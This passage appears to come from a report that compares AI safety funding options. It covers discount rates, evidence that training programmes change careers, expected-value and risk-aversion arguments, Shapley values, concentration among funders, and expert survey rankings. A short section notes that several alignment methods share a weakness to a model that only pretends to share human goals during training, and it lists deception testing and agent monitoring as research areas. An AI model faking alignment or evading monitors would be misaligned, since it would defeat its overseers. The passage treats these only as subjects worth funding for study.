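of a year today, so one year now equals about six then. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent *more* valuable each year would value that later year at 1.2⁸ = 4.3 years today. The two views differ by a factor of about 25, enough to reverse many comparisons between students and professionals.

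The model's ranking changes with the discount rate. A high rate favours the professional events and, among the student programmes, the student group, because some of its members can start research soon. With a strong enough preference for later research, the undergraduate stipends rank above everything else, including the social.

As of late 2026, a fixed discount rate describes the problem poorly for anyone who expects a deadline. If only research from the next five years will help, a researcher who starts today contributes 3.4 discounted years of work, while a student who starts in four years contributes 0.4. If the deadline is three years away, the student contributes nothing, whatever the discount rate.

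But students may start doing useful work sooner than the model assumes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of Coefficient Giving's field-building team, says that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. The author therefore thinks short timelines mainly weaken the case for programmes for high school students. A commenter who expects AI to outperform leading experts by about 2028 guessed that half of the people who enter the field in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. Another commenter replied that very little of people's impact comes from their research, and that newcomers can use the same AI models to learn faster.

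The disagreement matters less for policy and communications work, as the first commenter conceded. For research training, the resulting practical rule is to prefer older students and mid-career professionals unless the foundation expects trainees to have at least five years or so in which their work will matter.

### The case from multiplication

The simple argument for field-building is that someone who could do safety research can give the field nearly two careers instead of one by spending a little time persuading an equally able friend to do it for life. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many of the marginal hires at large safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining field-building groups. In 2021 its author considered Coefficient's field-building grants several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as its technical grants, but thinks the technical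 options have improved a lot since then.

The argument depends on evidence that programmes change careers. In 2023 Coefficient's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Twenty-five percent named university groups and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours. Sixty percent named at least one thing the team was funding.

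This is encouraging, but the team found some of the respondents through the programmes themselves, and people may be more likely to mention a funder's projects when that funder is asking. The survey also left out people who attended a university group and then went into an unrelated career, so even an influence that every respondent listed could have changed the careers of very few of the people it reached.

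### What happened to the participants

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates how many careers the camp changed. The camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb looked up 101 people from three camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety since attending but not before. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly turned towards safety.

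Arb also surveyed participants. About a tenth responded, and four of those 24 (17 percent) said the camp was pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the others, the share among all participants is 1.6 percent. Arb settled on an estimate of 5 to 10 percent. With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, that implies a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the most optimistic and most pessimistic combinations. At 1.6 percent, the cost would be $37,500 to $187,500.

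At $30,000 each, $1 million produces 33 new researchers. If each does ten years of average work, their total is about 150 QARYs after discounting. The total falls to 75 if half of them become engineers, whose work hardly counts in the CAIS model, and a three-year wait before they start halves it again. The result, just under 40 QARYs, is close to the score for funding a PhD student directly.

The camp commissioned the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors are former participants. They did not judge the quality of anyone's research. They tentatively preferred spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher over spending $80,000 to support an existing one for a year. But whether that is the better choice depends on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a company or a government does, the funder gets the later research for free. If the same funder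 has to pay and is short of money, each new researcher competes with an established one for funding.

The larger programmes publish more impressive outcomes with less analysis. MATS, which has trained 446 fellows, says that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and about 10 percent have co-founded start-ups in the field. One response to its 2024 alumni survey said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wouldn't exist without the programme. Apollo's founder says the same in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. His account is better evidence than a job title, because he knows what he was doing before and where he met his first colleagues. But it can't rule out that he would have started something similar a year later without MATS.

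A newer survey from the third quarter of 2025 has 123 respondents. An analysis of it for MATS treats the answers as an upper bound, since successful alumni are more likely to reply. As benefits of the programme, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV may only move one applicant ahead of another, although it also saves employers some work in finding good people.

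BlueDot Impact, which runs short online courses, claims that 25 percent of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. It also says it has over 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If the 25 percent applied to all alumni, over 2,500 would have found such roles, which would be a large part of the field. More likely, "impactful roles" includes jobs outside AI safety, or the figure covers only some of the courses. A funder can't use the figure in the formula without knowing which roles and courses it includes.

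None of these figures comes with a control group, and no training programme in the field seems to have published results with one. The programmes could use their own records to build a reasonable substitute. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort, about 600 reached the final stage and about 120 got offers. Comparing the last applicants it accepted with the first it rejected would remove much of the effect of selection, because the two groups were almost equally strong.

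Such a comparison would need more than one cohort. Suppose 60 of 100 people just above the line end up in safety work, and 50 of 100 just below it. The difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 750 people in each group, the margin would be about 5 points. A funder would also learn little about the very best fellows, who may account for most of a programme's impact but are never close to the line. But a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places needs to know about the people near the line.

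Rapid growth may also lower the field's average quality. *AI safety undervalues founders* replies that a larger field can achieve more even if its average researcher is weaker, which is sound as long as weak research does no harm. It also argues that later programmes and funders can keep their standards high, but that depends on grantmakers and mentors having time to turn people away, and both are already short of time.

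### From research to lives

A foundation that funds only safety research can compare projects in QARYs without converting them into lives, because the conversion would multiply every option by the same number. The conversion matters when comparing safety research with policy work or malaria nets, and the largest claims for AI safety depend on it.

Suppose $1 billion lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The expected number of lives saved is

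8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million

at a cost of $125 each. If the money lowers the chance by only one in a million, it saves 8,000 expected lives at $125,000 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would be 40 times worse than the first estimate and 25 times better than the second. The two are equal when $1 billion lowers the chance by one in 40,000.

Nobody can measure the 0.1 points, so it has to come from other guesses. A funder might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, which many people would dispute, and think that enough safety work could prevent a fifth of that. If $1 billion buys a twentieth of the work required, the reduction is

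0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

If each guess is ten times too high, the answer is one in a million. Three errors of that size, all in the same direction, are enough to change a figure from $125 to $125,000.

The 0.1-point figure is within reason, however. At 0.1 points per $1 billion, eliminating a 10 percent risk would take $100 billion, even with no diminishing returns. Someone who thinks $1 billion achieves a thousand times less must believe either that the risk is very small or that the work is nearly useless.

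CAIS considered converting QARYs into reduced risk but noted that this requires strong assumptions. If the $1 billion buys 100,000 QARYs, or 100 per $1 million, and together they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each QARY saves 80 expected lives. Atlas would then save a life for about $2,700, and the NeurIPS social would save one for 43 cents. The 43-cent figure is a much better reason to doubt the model's estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million for the social than to fund more socials.

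### Whether the money could raise the risk

The calculation also holds only if safety work makes AI safer. Arb Research says that its assessment depends on more safety research being good, and that this may be false if the research also increases the danger from AI. For example, a technique for making models follow instructions reliably also makes them more useful to customers, which brings in money for building more powerful ones. Training programmes can also increase the danger if their graduates join AI companies and speed up the companies' work.

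Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the billion lowers the risk by 0.15 points and a 20 percent chance that it raises the risk by 0.1 points. The expected reduction is

0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 points

and a life still costs $125. If the possible increase is 0.5 points, the expected reduction falls to 0.02 points and a life costs $625. At 0.6 points, the money does no expected good at all. Larger stakes can't rescue the argument here, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

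One reply is based on neglectedness. AI companies already spend far more on making models capable than anyone spends on making them safe, so the same amount of help adds proportionally less to capabilities than to safety. This is a good argument about money and staff time, but a weaker one about ideas, because a single new technique can speed up a whole industry.

A funder can also judge the danger project by project. A test that reveals dangerous behaviour, for instance, probably does less to speed up AI than a method that makes models better at long tasks. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accepts that field-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off potential allies or give power to people who do harm, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud. The paper's best guess is that the benefits have clearly outweighed such harms,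 but that guess comes from someone whose job is to fund this work. The paper suggests that people who doubt it look for specific projects they would still support.

### Whether tiny probabilities should count

Even on the optimistic estimate, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the billion dollars changes nothing. A risk-neutral funder would still spend it if the possible benefit were large enough. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* illustrates the problem with this reasoning using a case philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims magical powers asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think the stranger is to deliver, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

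The argument for $125 doesn't go that far, because it counts only people alive today and one in a thousand isn't an absurdly small probability. People insure their houses against smaller risks. But advocates often count future generations too. If a catastrophe would prevent the births of 10 trillion people, even a one-in-a-million reduction in risk costs about $100 per life, and the result depends almost entirely on people who may never exist.

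Someone who dislikes long shots can use a rule other than maximizing expected value, and Rethink Priorities describes three kinds of risk aversion. For example, the philosopher Lara Buchak's formula gives extra weight to worse outcomes, and one simple version does this by squaring the probability of the better outcome.

A funder who wants to avoid disasters would apply the formula to the state of the world. The chance of survival rises from 90 to 90.1 percent, and squaring both gives

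0.901² − 0.9² = 0.0018

This is more than the original 0.001, so a life costs about $69 and the case for AI safety gets stronger. A funder who wants to avoid wasting money would instead apply the formula to the difference the money makes. The chance of making any difference is 0.001, which the formula squares to one in a million, so a life costs $125,000. The same formula can therefore make the grant look nearly twice as good or a thousand times worse, depending on what the funder applies it to.

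The third kind of risk aversion Rethink Priorities describes is ambiguity aversion, or avoiding bets whose probabilities are guesses. A funder with this attitude would prefer malaria nets, which have been tested in trials, to almost any AI safety project.

One reply to the worry about wasted money is that no funder acts alone. If the whole field has a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would be odd for each of 50 funders to refuse to contribute because its own share of that chance is only 0.1 percent. This reply depends on the field's total chance being substantial, so it doesn't help persuade someone who thinks that chance is one in a million.

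Rethink Priorities also tested the case by counting only the next few generations. It found that plausible projects to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, were probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health projects. If a global health charity saves a life for $5,000, these projects would save one for about $500 at best. This is still a strong case for funding AI safety, but it is far from overwhelming, and some kinds of risk aversion would reverse it.

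### Whether anyone can estimate the long run

Including the distant future in the estimate requires an assumption about how much extinction risk remains after the danger from AI has passed. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction in every century, surviving this one brings an average of nine more centuries. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent after this century, survival brings about 10,000 more. The same reduction in risk today is worth roughly 1,000 times as much in the second case.

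The time of perils hypothesis is that the present is unusually dangerous and the future will be much safer. Rethink Priorities concludes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few assumptions like this one. It also argues that estimates of effects further in the future should carry less weight because uncertainty grows with time.

Some philosophers go further and say we are clueless about the long run, meaning we can't tell whether an action's total effects will be good or bad. Saving a life today changes who meets whom, which children are born and what they do, and those effects may be larger than the one the donor intended. The usual reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in the expected value.

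That reply works when there is no evidence either way, as with the descendants of one person saved from malaria. It works less well for AI safety, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. A method for controlling powerful AI might prevent a takeover by machines, but it might also help a small group of people take over and stay in power. These possibilities don't cancel just because both are uncertain, so a funder has to weigh them. A funder who finds that hopeless can leave out the distant future and count only people alive now. The case for AI safety then depends mostly on whether $1 billion lowers the risk by more than one in 40,000.

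## Projects that depend on one another

A project's value can depend on whether other projects succeed, which the estimates so far leave out. A test for dangerous abilities in AI models is worth little if no company runs it, and a second way to fix a flaw is worth less once the first one works.

Two projects are *complements* if each is worth more when the other succeeds, and *substitutes* if each is worth less. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives an extreme case of complements. A pair of gloves sells for $1 and odd gloves are worthless, so a left glove is worth $1 to someone who has a right one and nothing to anyone else. If there is only one right glove, two left gloves are substitutes, because the second adds nothing.

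### A chain of steps

Suppose that a test for dangerous capabilities lowers the risk from AI only if three things happen. Researchers have to develop a test that works (probability 0.6), companies have to adopt it (0.5), and regulators have to rely on the results (0.4). These figures are invented, and the second and third assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole chain works is

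0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Adding 0.1 to the weakest step, the regulators, raises this to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, a gain of 0.03. Adding 0.1 to the strongest step, the research, raises it to 0.14, a gain of 0.02. The gain from improving a step is the improvement multiplied by the probabilities of the other steps, so the same improvement helps most at the weakest step.

A step may be weak because it is hard to change, so the weakest step isn't always the best one to fund. Here, funding work on the regulators is better only if adding 0.1 to that step costs less than 1.5 times as much as adding 0.1 to the research.

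A funder who looks at one step at a time can also undervalue a combined effort. Suppose companies and regulators both start at 0.1, giving the chain a 0.006 chance. Raising either to 0.2 adds 0.006 to that chance, but raising both adds 0.018, which is 50% more than the two separate gains combined.

Some real tests have completed the first two steps. Coefficient Giving reports in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it funded Cybench, which tests hacking skills, and LAB-Bench, which tests biology skills, and that evaluators now use both to check leading models before release. Coefficient chose these as examples of success, so they show that such a chain can work but not how often it does.

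### Two ways to solve the same problem

Now suppose that two research approaches each have a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, that either would be enough, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

The second approach adds 0.21, because it matters only in the 70 percent of cases where the first fails. A funder who valued them separately and added the results would get 0.6.

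The second approach adds less if the two tend to fail together. If it has only a 0.15 chance of succeeding when the first has failed, it adds 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. A different approach with unrelated weaknesses and a 0.2 chance of success would add 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The foundation should prefer the different approach, although it looks worse on its own.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making AI models behave as intended. If ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 percent, the same as with one method.

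One paper compares seven AI safety methods against seven problems that might defeat them. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. One alternative uses AI ratings, and another has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five problems, including a model that only pretends to share human goals during training. A funder that backs all three may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

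Debate and representation engineering have fewer weaknesses in common. In debate, AI models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. The only problem that clearly threatens both is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether they work well together.

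Their comparison rests on judgement, and they call it exploratory. Two methods with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. The foundation couldn't get a figure like 0.15 from their work, but it could ask applicants what would make their approach fail and whether the same thing would make the projects it already funds fail.

### When three funders claim the same success

Suppose three funders each pay for one step of the testing chain. If any one of them withdrew, the chain would fail, so each can correctly claim a counterfactual impact of 0.12. Their claims add up to 0.36, three times the actual benefit. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the claims are each correct but should not be added, because each funder is comparing the actual world with a different alternative.

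Correct claims can still lead to bad spending. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, imagines four charities that each spend $500 to persuade the same person to give $1,000. Each reports raising $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

The same could happen with the chain. Suppose each step costs $4 million and success would do 80 units of good, so the expected value is 0.12 × 80 = 9.6 units. A funder who assumes the other two will pay expects 2.4 units per $1 million, but the whole chain costs $12 million and yields only 0.8 units per $1 million. If the funding bar is 1 unit per $1 million, the third funder should pay if the other two have already spent their money. If nobody has committed, the three should judge the chain as a whole and turn it down.

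Real overlaps are usually smaller, since another group might have stepped in. One commenter on Joey's post says 80,000 Hours rarely claims more than 30 percent of the credit for a career change, and mostly assumes that it made the change happen six months to four years sooner. Another commenter, who assessed policy groups, asked them what share of the credit they deserved and got answers like "40%", which meant little. Asking when the policy would have changed without them worked better.

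### Shapley values

There is a standard way to divide a joint achievement into shares that add up correctly. Imagine the participants joining one at a time in a random order, and give each the value it adds on arrival. A participant's *Shapley value* is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = average of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where v is what a group can achieve on its own. In the chain, the first two funders to arrive add nothing and the last adds 0.12. Each comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 0.12 × 2/6 = 0.04. With two funders of substitute approaches, the first to arrive adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.21, so each gets the average, 0.255.

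| Case | Total benefit | Counterfactual impact of each funder | Sum of counterfactual impacts | Shapley value of each funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three steps | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Two independent substitutes | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.255 |

The counterfactual impacts of individual projects add up to more than their combined impact when the projects are complements, and to less when they are substitutes. *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each had a counterfactual impact of roughly zero, because the other would have invented it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of half the invention's total value.

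The same essay recommends using Shapley values to choose what to fund. For example, if Alice and Bob each have $1,000, they can together pay for one project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project, so if they compare counterfactual impact they choose that project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones, so comparing Shapley values leads them to choose the separate projects.

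Shapley values can lead a funder to choose the worse option. Suppose Bob will certainly pay for a project worth 30 units, and Alice can either give to the same project, which has no use for more money, or fund another worth 10. If both back the first project, each has a Shapley value of 15, so Alice prefers it to the 10 units she would get from the other. The total is then 30 units instead of 40. Comparing counterfactual impact would have led Alice to fund the second project, because her counterfactual impact on the first is zero.

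Shapley values assign credit, but a funder deciding what to fund next needs to know how much the total would change. If two funders have already paid for their steps in the chain, the third adds 0.12, whatever share of the credit it gets afterwards. Alice and Bob's problem is that each takes the other's choice as fixed. They can solve it by talking, comparing the totals of 15 and 20, and agreeing to fund separate projects.

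Shapley values are still useful for dividing a prize or judging a funder's record, but the shares depend on who counts as a participant. If the research group, the companies and the regulators are each as necessary as the three funders, there are six participants and each gets 0.02.

### Projects with a minimum size

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes a farmer who has to clear rocks that take two people to lift. If she tries one worker, sees no result and concludes that workers are useless, she will never hire a second.

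The organisation that audits AI companies might have a minimum size. Suppose it needs $3 million for secure offices, lawyers and several specialists before any company will let it in, and with that money it is worth the 5 units estimated earlier. Giving $1 million each to three such groups would achieve nothing unless other donors made up the difference, while giving $3 million to one would buy the full 5 units. One comment on *A cause can be too neglected* suggests estimating the value of the grant a funder plans to make instead of the value of one extra dollar, which is clearly right for a project with a minimum size.

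Often nobody knows the minimum. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from $1 million to $5 million, the first $1 million achieves nothing, but each further $1 million adds a 25 percent chance of reaching it, worth 1.25 units. A group that has spent $2 million without results may therefore still be worth funding.

Côté and Steuwer think the problem is worst for social change. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up, but nobody could have known in advance how large that minority had to be. A campaign for an AI safety law may also show no benefit until it wins, so a funder that relies on past results per dollar will be biased against policy work. Hopeless campaigns show no benefit either, so the foundation could look for earlier signs of progress, such as how many legislators have promised their votes.

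Returns can also rise within an organisation that is already working. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that the fifth employee can easily add more than the fourth, because staff can specialise and fixed costs such as registration don't grow with each hire. 80,000 Hours guesses that donors put too much into starting projects and too little into expanding small ones. The article's main example is the falling cost per new member at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The argument is weaker for an AI safety group that can't find anyone good to hire.

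### When most of the money comes from one funder

Benjamin Todd estimates in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that over half of philanthropic AI safety money comes from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor. He adds that groups often get 80 percent of their funding from this donor. Based on the 2026 figures in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient's share is still a little over half, or 65 percent without the OpenAI Foundation.

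A dominant funder's mistakes affect the whole field. Suppose a competent funder wrongly rejects 30 percent of good projects. If a second funder wrongly rejects the same share, but independently of the first, only 9 percent of good projects are rejected by both. If the second copies the first, the figure stays at 30 percent.

Coefficient gives an example of such a mistake. It admits that it was slow to act on its view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable, and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants. That fund gave about $10 million in 2025, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, so it could fill only a small part of the gap.

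More donors won't necessarily make funding decisions more independent. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers. If those advisers share the same views, the new donors will make the same mistakes.

Independence also has a drawback, because a harmful project needs only one funder to approve it. If ten funders judge such a project independently and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Independent funding is therefore safest for projects that would only waste money if they failed, such as most small research grants. A funder considering political advocacy that others have rejected should first find out whether they rejected it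 because they expected a backlash.

### The claim of 2 to 5 times

Coefficient wrote on its website in October 2025 that it believes it can typically recommend opportunities to other donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' *marginal* AI safety grants, meaning its least valuable ones. People who argue for independent funders often cite this figure as a comparison with what Good Ventures funds, without specifying marginal grants. The page includes no calculation or list of grants. On it, Coefficient also invites donors who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

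Coefficient gives four reasons for the difference:

- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent work, possibly including some conservative policy groups.
- Many groups need varied donors, since a European policy group, for example, has more influence with European money.
- Other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots.
- The field as a whole has too little money.

The last reason can't explain a gap of 2 to 5 times, because a shortage of money across the field makes Good Ventures' grants more valuable too.

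Some groups also limit the share of their budget that comes from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. The value of this match depends on how Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar. If its marginal dollar does 1 unit of good elsewhere and a dollar given to the group does 2, the outside dollar does 2 units of good directly and adds 1 more by moving Good Ventures' dollar to the group, for a total of 3. If a dollar given to the group also does only 1 unit of good, the match adds nothing.

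Todd, who recommended grants in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, provides some separate support for the claim. He estimated that groups in the categories Good Ventures had stopped funding faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high. This is also one person's judgement, but he reached it by comparing applications in a different fund.

Both estimates predate this year's growth in funding. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the other funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* expect to give about 3.4 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while Coefficient plans to give 2.5 times as much. If returns are logarithmic and the two pools of money go to separate projects, the advantage shrinks from 2 to 5 times to about 1.5 to 3.6 times. The pools overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but the foundation shouldn't assume last year's figure still holds.

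The figure also applies to grants that Coefficient recommends. If the foundation spends its $10 million on these grants, it can support work that Good Ventures won't fund and give groups a second source of income, but it will still share most of Coefficient's blind spots. To correct them, it would need a grantmaker who is willing to disagree with Coefficient and right often enough to help.

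## Scoring options in a comparison table

A grantmaker who is willing to disagree with Coefficient still has to compare the foundation's own options, usually in a table. Each row is an option, each column is a criterion such as importance or cost, and a rule combines the columns into one score. The scores depend mostly on how the grantmaker sets up the rows, columns and scale.

### Making the table

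The options have to be of similar scope. The foundation can't sensibly compare "technical research" with "a group that audits AI companies", because the first is a field with hundreds of projects and the second is a single grant. It could instead ask what $3 million over two years would achieve on each pathway. Fixing the amount also prevents an option from scoring higher just because an advocate gave it a grander name.

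Each criterion should measure something different. If a table has columns for importance, severity and urgency, a project on a frightening risk may get credit for the same thing three times. Neglectedness is especially easy to count twice. Suppose the tractability column scores projects on what an *extra* $3 million would achieve. A proper estimate already accounts for the money that others spend, so a neglectedness column would penalise crowded areas again.

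Each point on the scale needs a specific description. Otherwise, one scorer may use "high importance" for a risk to thousands of people and another for a risk to billions.

The effect of a criterion's weight depends on how much the scores on that criterion vary. Suppose importance and tractability each count for half, but every option scores between 4 and 4.5 on importance and between 2 and 5 on tractability. Tractability then almost entirely determines the ranking. It is better to score the options first, then set the weights by comparing how much the gap between the worst and best scores matters on each criterion.

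### Adding or multiplying

Adding scores assumes that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. This is reasonable when the criteria measure separate benefits. For example, a fellowship might produce both useful research and future grantmakers, and its value is the sum of the two.

Multiplying scores makes each criterion count for more when the others are high. This suits importance and tractability, because there is little point in solving a trivial problem or spending money on a serious one that money can't affect. An option that scores 5 and 1 has the same sum as one that scores 3 and 3, but their products are 5 and 9.

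Multiplying scores can rank options wrongly when the scale starts at 1. If a tractability of 1 means that money would achieve nothing, an option with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 1 should score 0, but it scores 5. An option that scores 2 on both would do some good but gets only 4. Renumbering the scale from 0 to 4 fixes this, because the first option then scores 0 and the second scores 1.

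Weights also work differently when scores are multiplied. Doubling every importance score doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a funder who wants importance to count for more has to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

On a logarithmic scale, adding points has the same effect as multiplying the quantities they stand for. 80,000 Hours uses logarithmic ITN scores, so it would be a mistake to multiply them instead of adding them.

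### How rating scales shrink large differences

Suppose each one-point step from 3 to 5 on an importance scale stands for ten times as much good. An option rated 5 then does 100 times as much good as one rated 3, but dividing the ratings makes it look only 1.67 times as good.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *AI Security Priorities*, a joint project of Irregular (a company that tests the security of AI systems), the research organisation RAND and several others. Experts rated the importance of security projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide.

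The conversion can change which project wins. If ten experts all give one project a 4, and give another three 5s and seven 3s, the first project wins on the original scale, with an average of 4 to 3.6. After the conversion, the second wins by 30.7 to 10. If a 5 really means ten times as much as a 4, the converted result is correct.

But single votes then matter a great deal. If one of ten raters changes a 5 to a 4, the project's average falls by 9 points, enough to move the most important project in the paper from first place to joint sixth.

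### A survey of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) scored 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only areas they knew, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

Respondents rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that about $10 million more over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

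| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
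| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The foundation's idea of funding research on deception does well here, but the order at the top depends on very few people. Only three rated the importance of the winning area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have been

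(14 ÷ 3) × 4.25 = 19.83

and it would have come third. With two 4s it would have come sixth.

Research on uncovering hidden abilities in AI models came sixth, with a score of 18.59. Sixteen people rated it, and they agreed unusually closely. If one of them had rated its importance a point lower, its score would have dropped by 0.27. The same change would have lowered the top area's score by 1.42, so a funder can reasonably trust the sixth place more than the first.

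Different people rated different areas, so a group of generous raters could raise its own field's scores. This is a concern because O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check for this bias.

Another 29 areas had too few ratings to appear in the ranking. They include tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. A funder who reads only the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low score.

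The scores also measure agreement rather than the size of an effect. If one expert is sure that an area would cut the risk by a tenth, and another is sure that a different area would cut it by nine tenths, both would answer 5. A disaster that kills 200 people and one that kills everybody both pass the threshold for severe harm. So an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as good a use of money as one that scores 10.

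### What $10 million over two years leaves out

The same respondents thought some work was very important but too slow or expensive for $10 million and two years. One example is access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They rated its importance 4.75, the same as testing for deception, but its tractability only 2.75. The product is 13.06, which ranks it 44th of the 76 areas.

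If a larger budget over five years raised its tractability to 4.25, its score would be 20.19, tied for third place with testing for deception. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this problem and list the important but less tractable areas separately. They suggest larger programmes of two to five years for these areas, most of which involve securing AI systems and the hardware they run on.

The definition suits the foundation fairly well, since its whole budget is $10 million, but it is a poor fit for Coefficient, which plans to spend 100 times as much this year alone. A large funder could ask the same experts to rate each area again for a budget of $100 million over five years and see which areas rise.

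The survey is also nearly two years old. Coefficient's spending on technical research more than tripled in 2025, so the next $10 million may achieve less in some of the top areas than respondents expected. The survey covers only technical research, so the foundation can use it to help choose among research grants but not to compare them with the policy grant.

### Important projects and cost-effective ones

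Gekker and colleagues ranked 68 security projects in two ways. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated importance, seven others estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. The second ranking uses the formula

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides a project's value equally among all the groups working on it, including the new one. If there are already nine groups, a new group gets one tenth of the value.

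| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A US strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing, which protects model weights and code while they are in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| A public hub of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The hub is about a fifth as important as confidential computing but roughly 100 times as cost-effective. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most cost-effective projects tend to be shared basics that the field still lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. The foundation should probably start from the most cost-effective projects, though a government could start from the most important ones.

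The foundation should also check how much money each project can use. A national strategy and a website of guidance differ greatly in scope, and the website might need only a small part of $10 million. Its high score doesn't help the foundation decide how to spend the rest. The formula also doesn't measure good per dollar, because "effort" includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. The count of existing efforts is rough too, because it gives a small team the same weight as a large one and leaves out work that companies keep secret.

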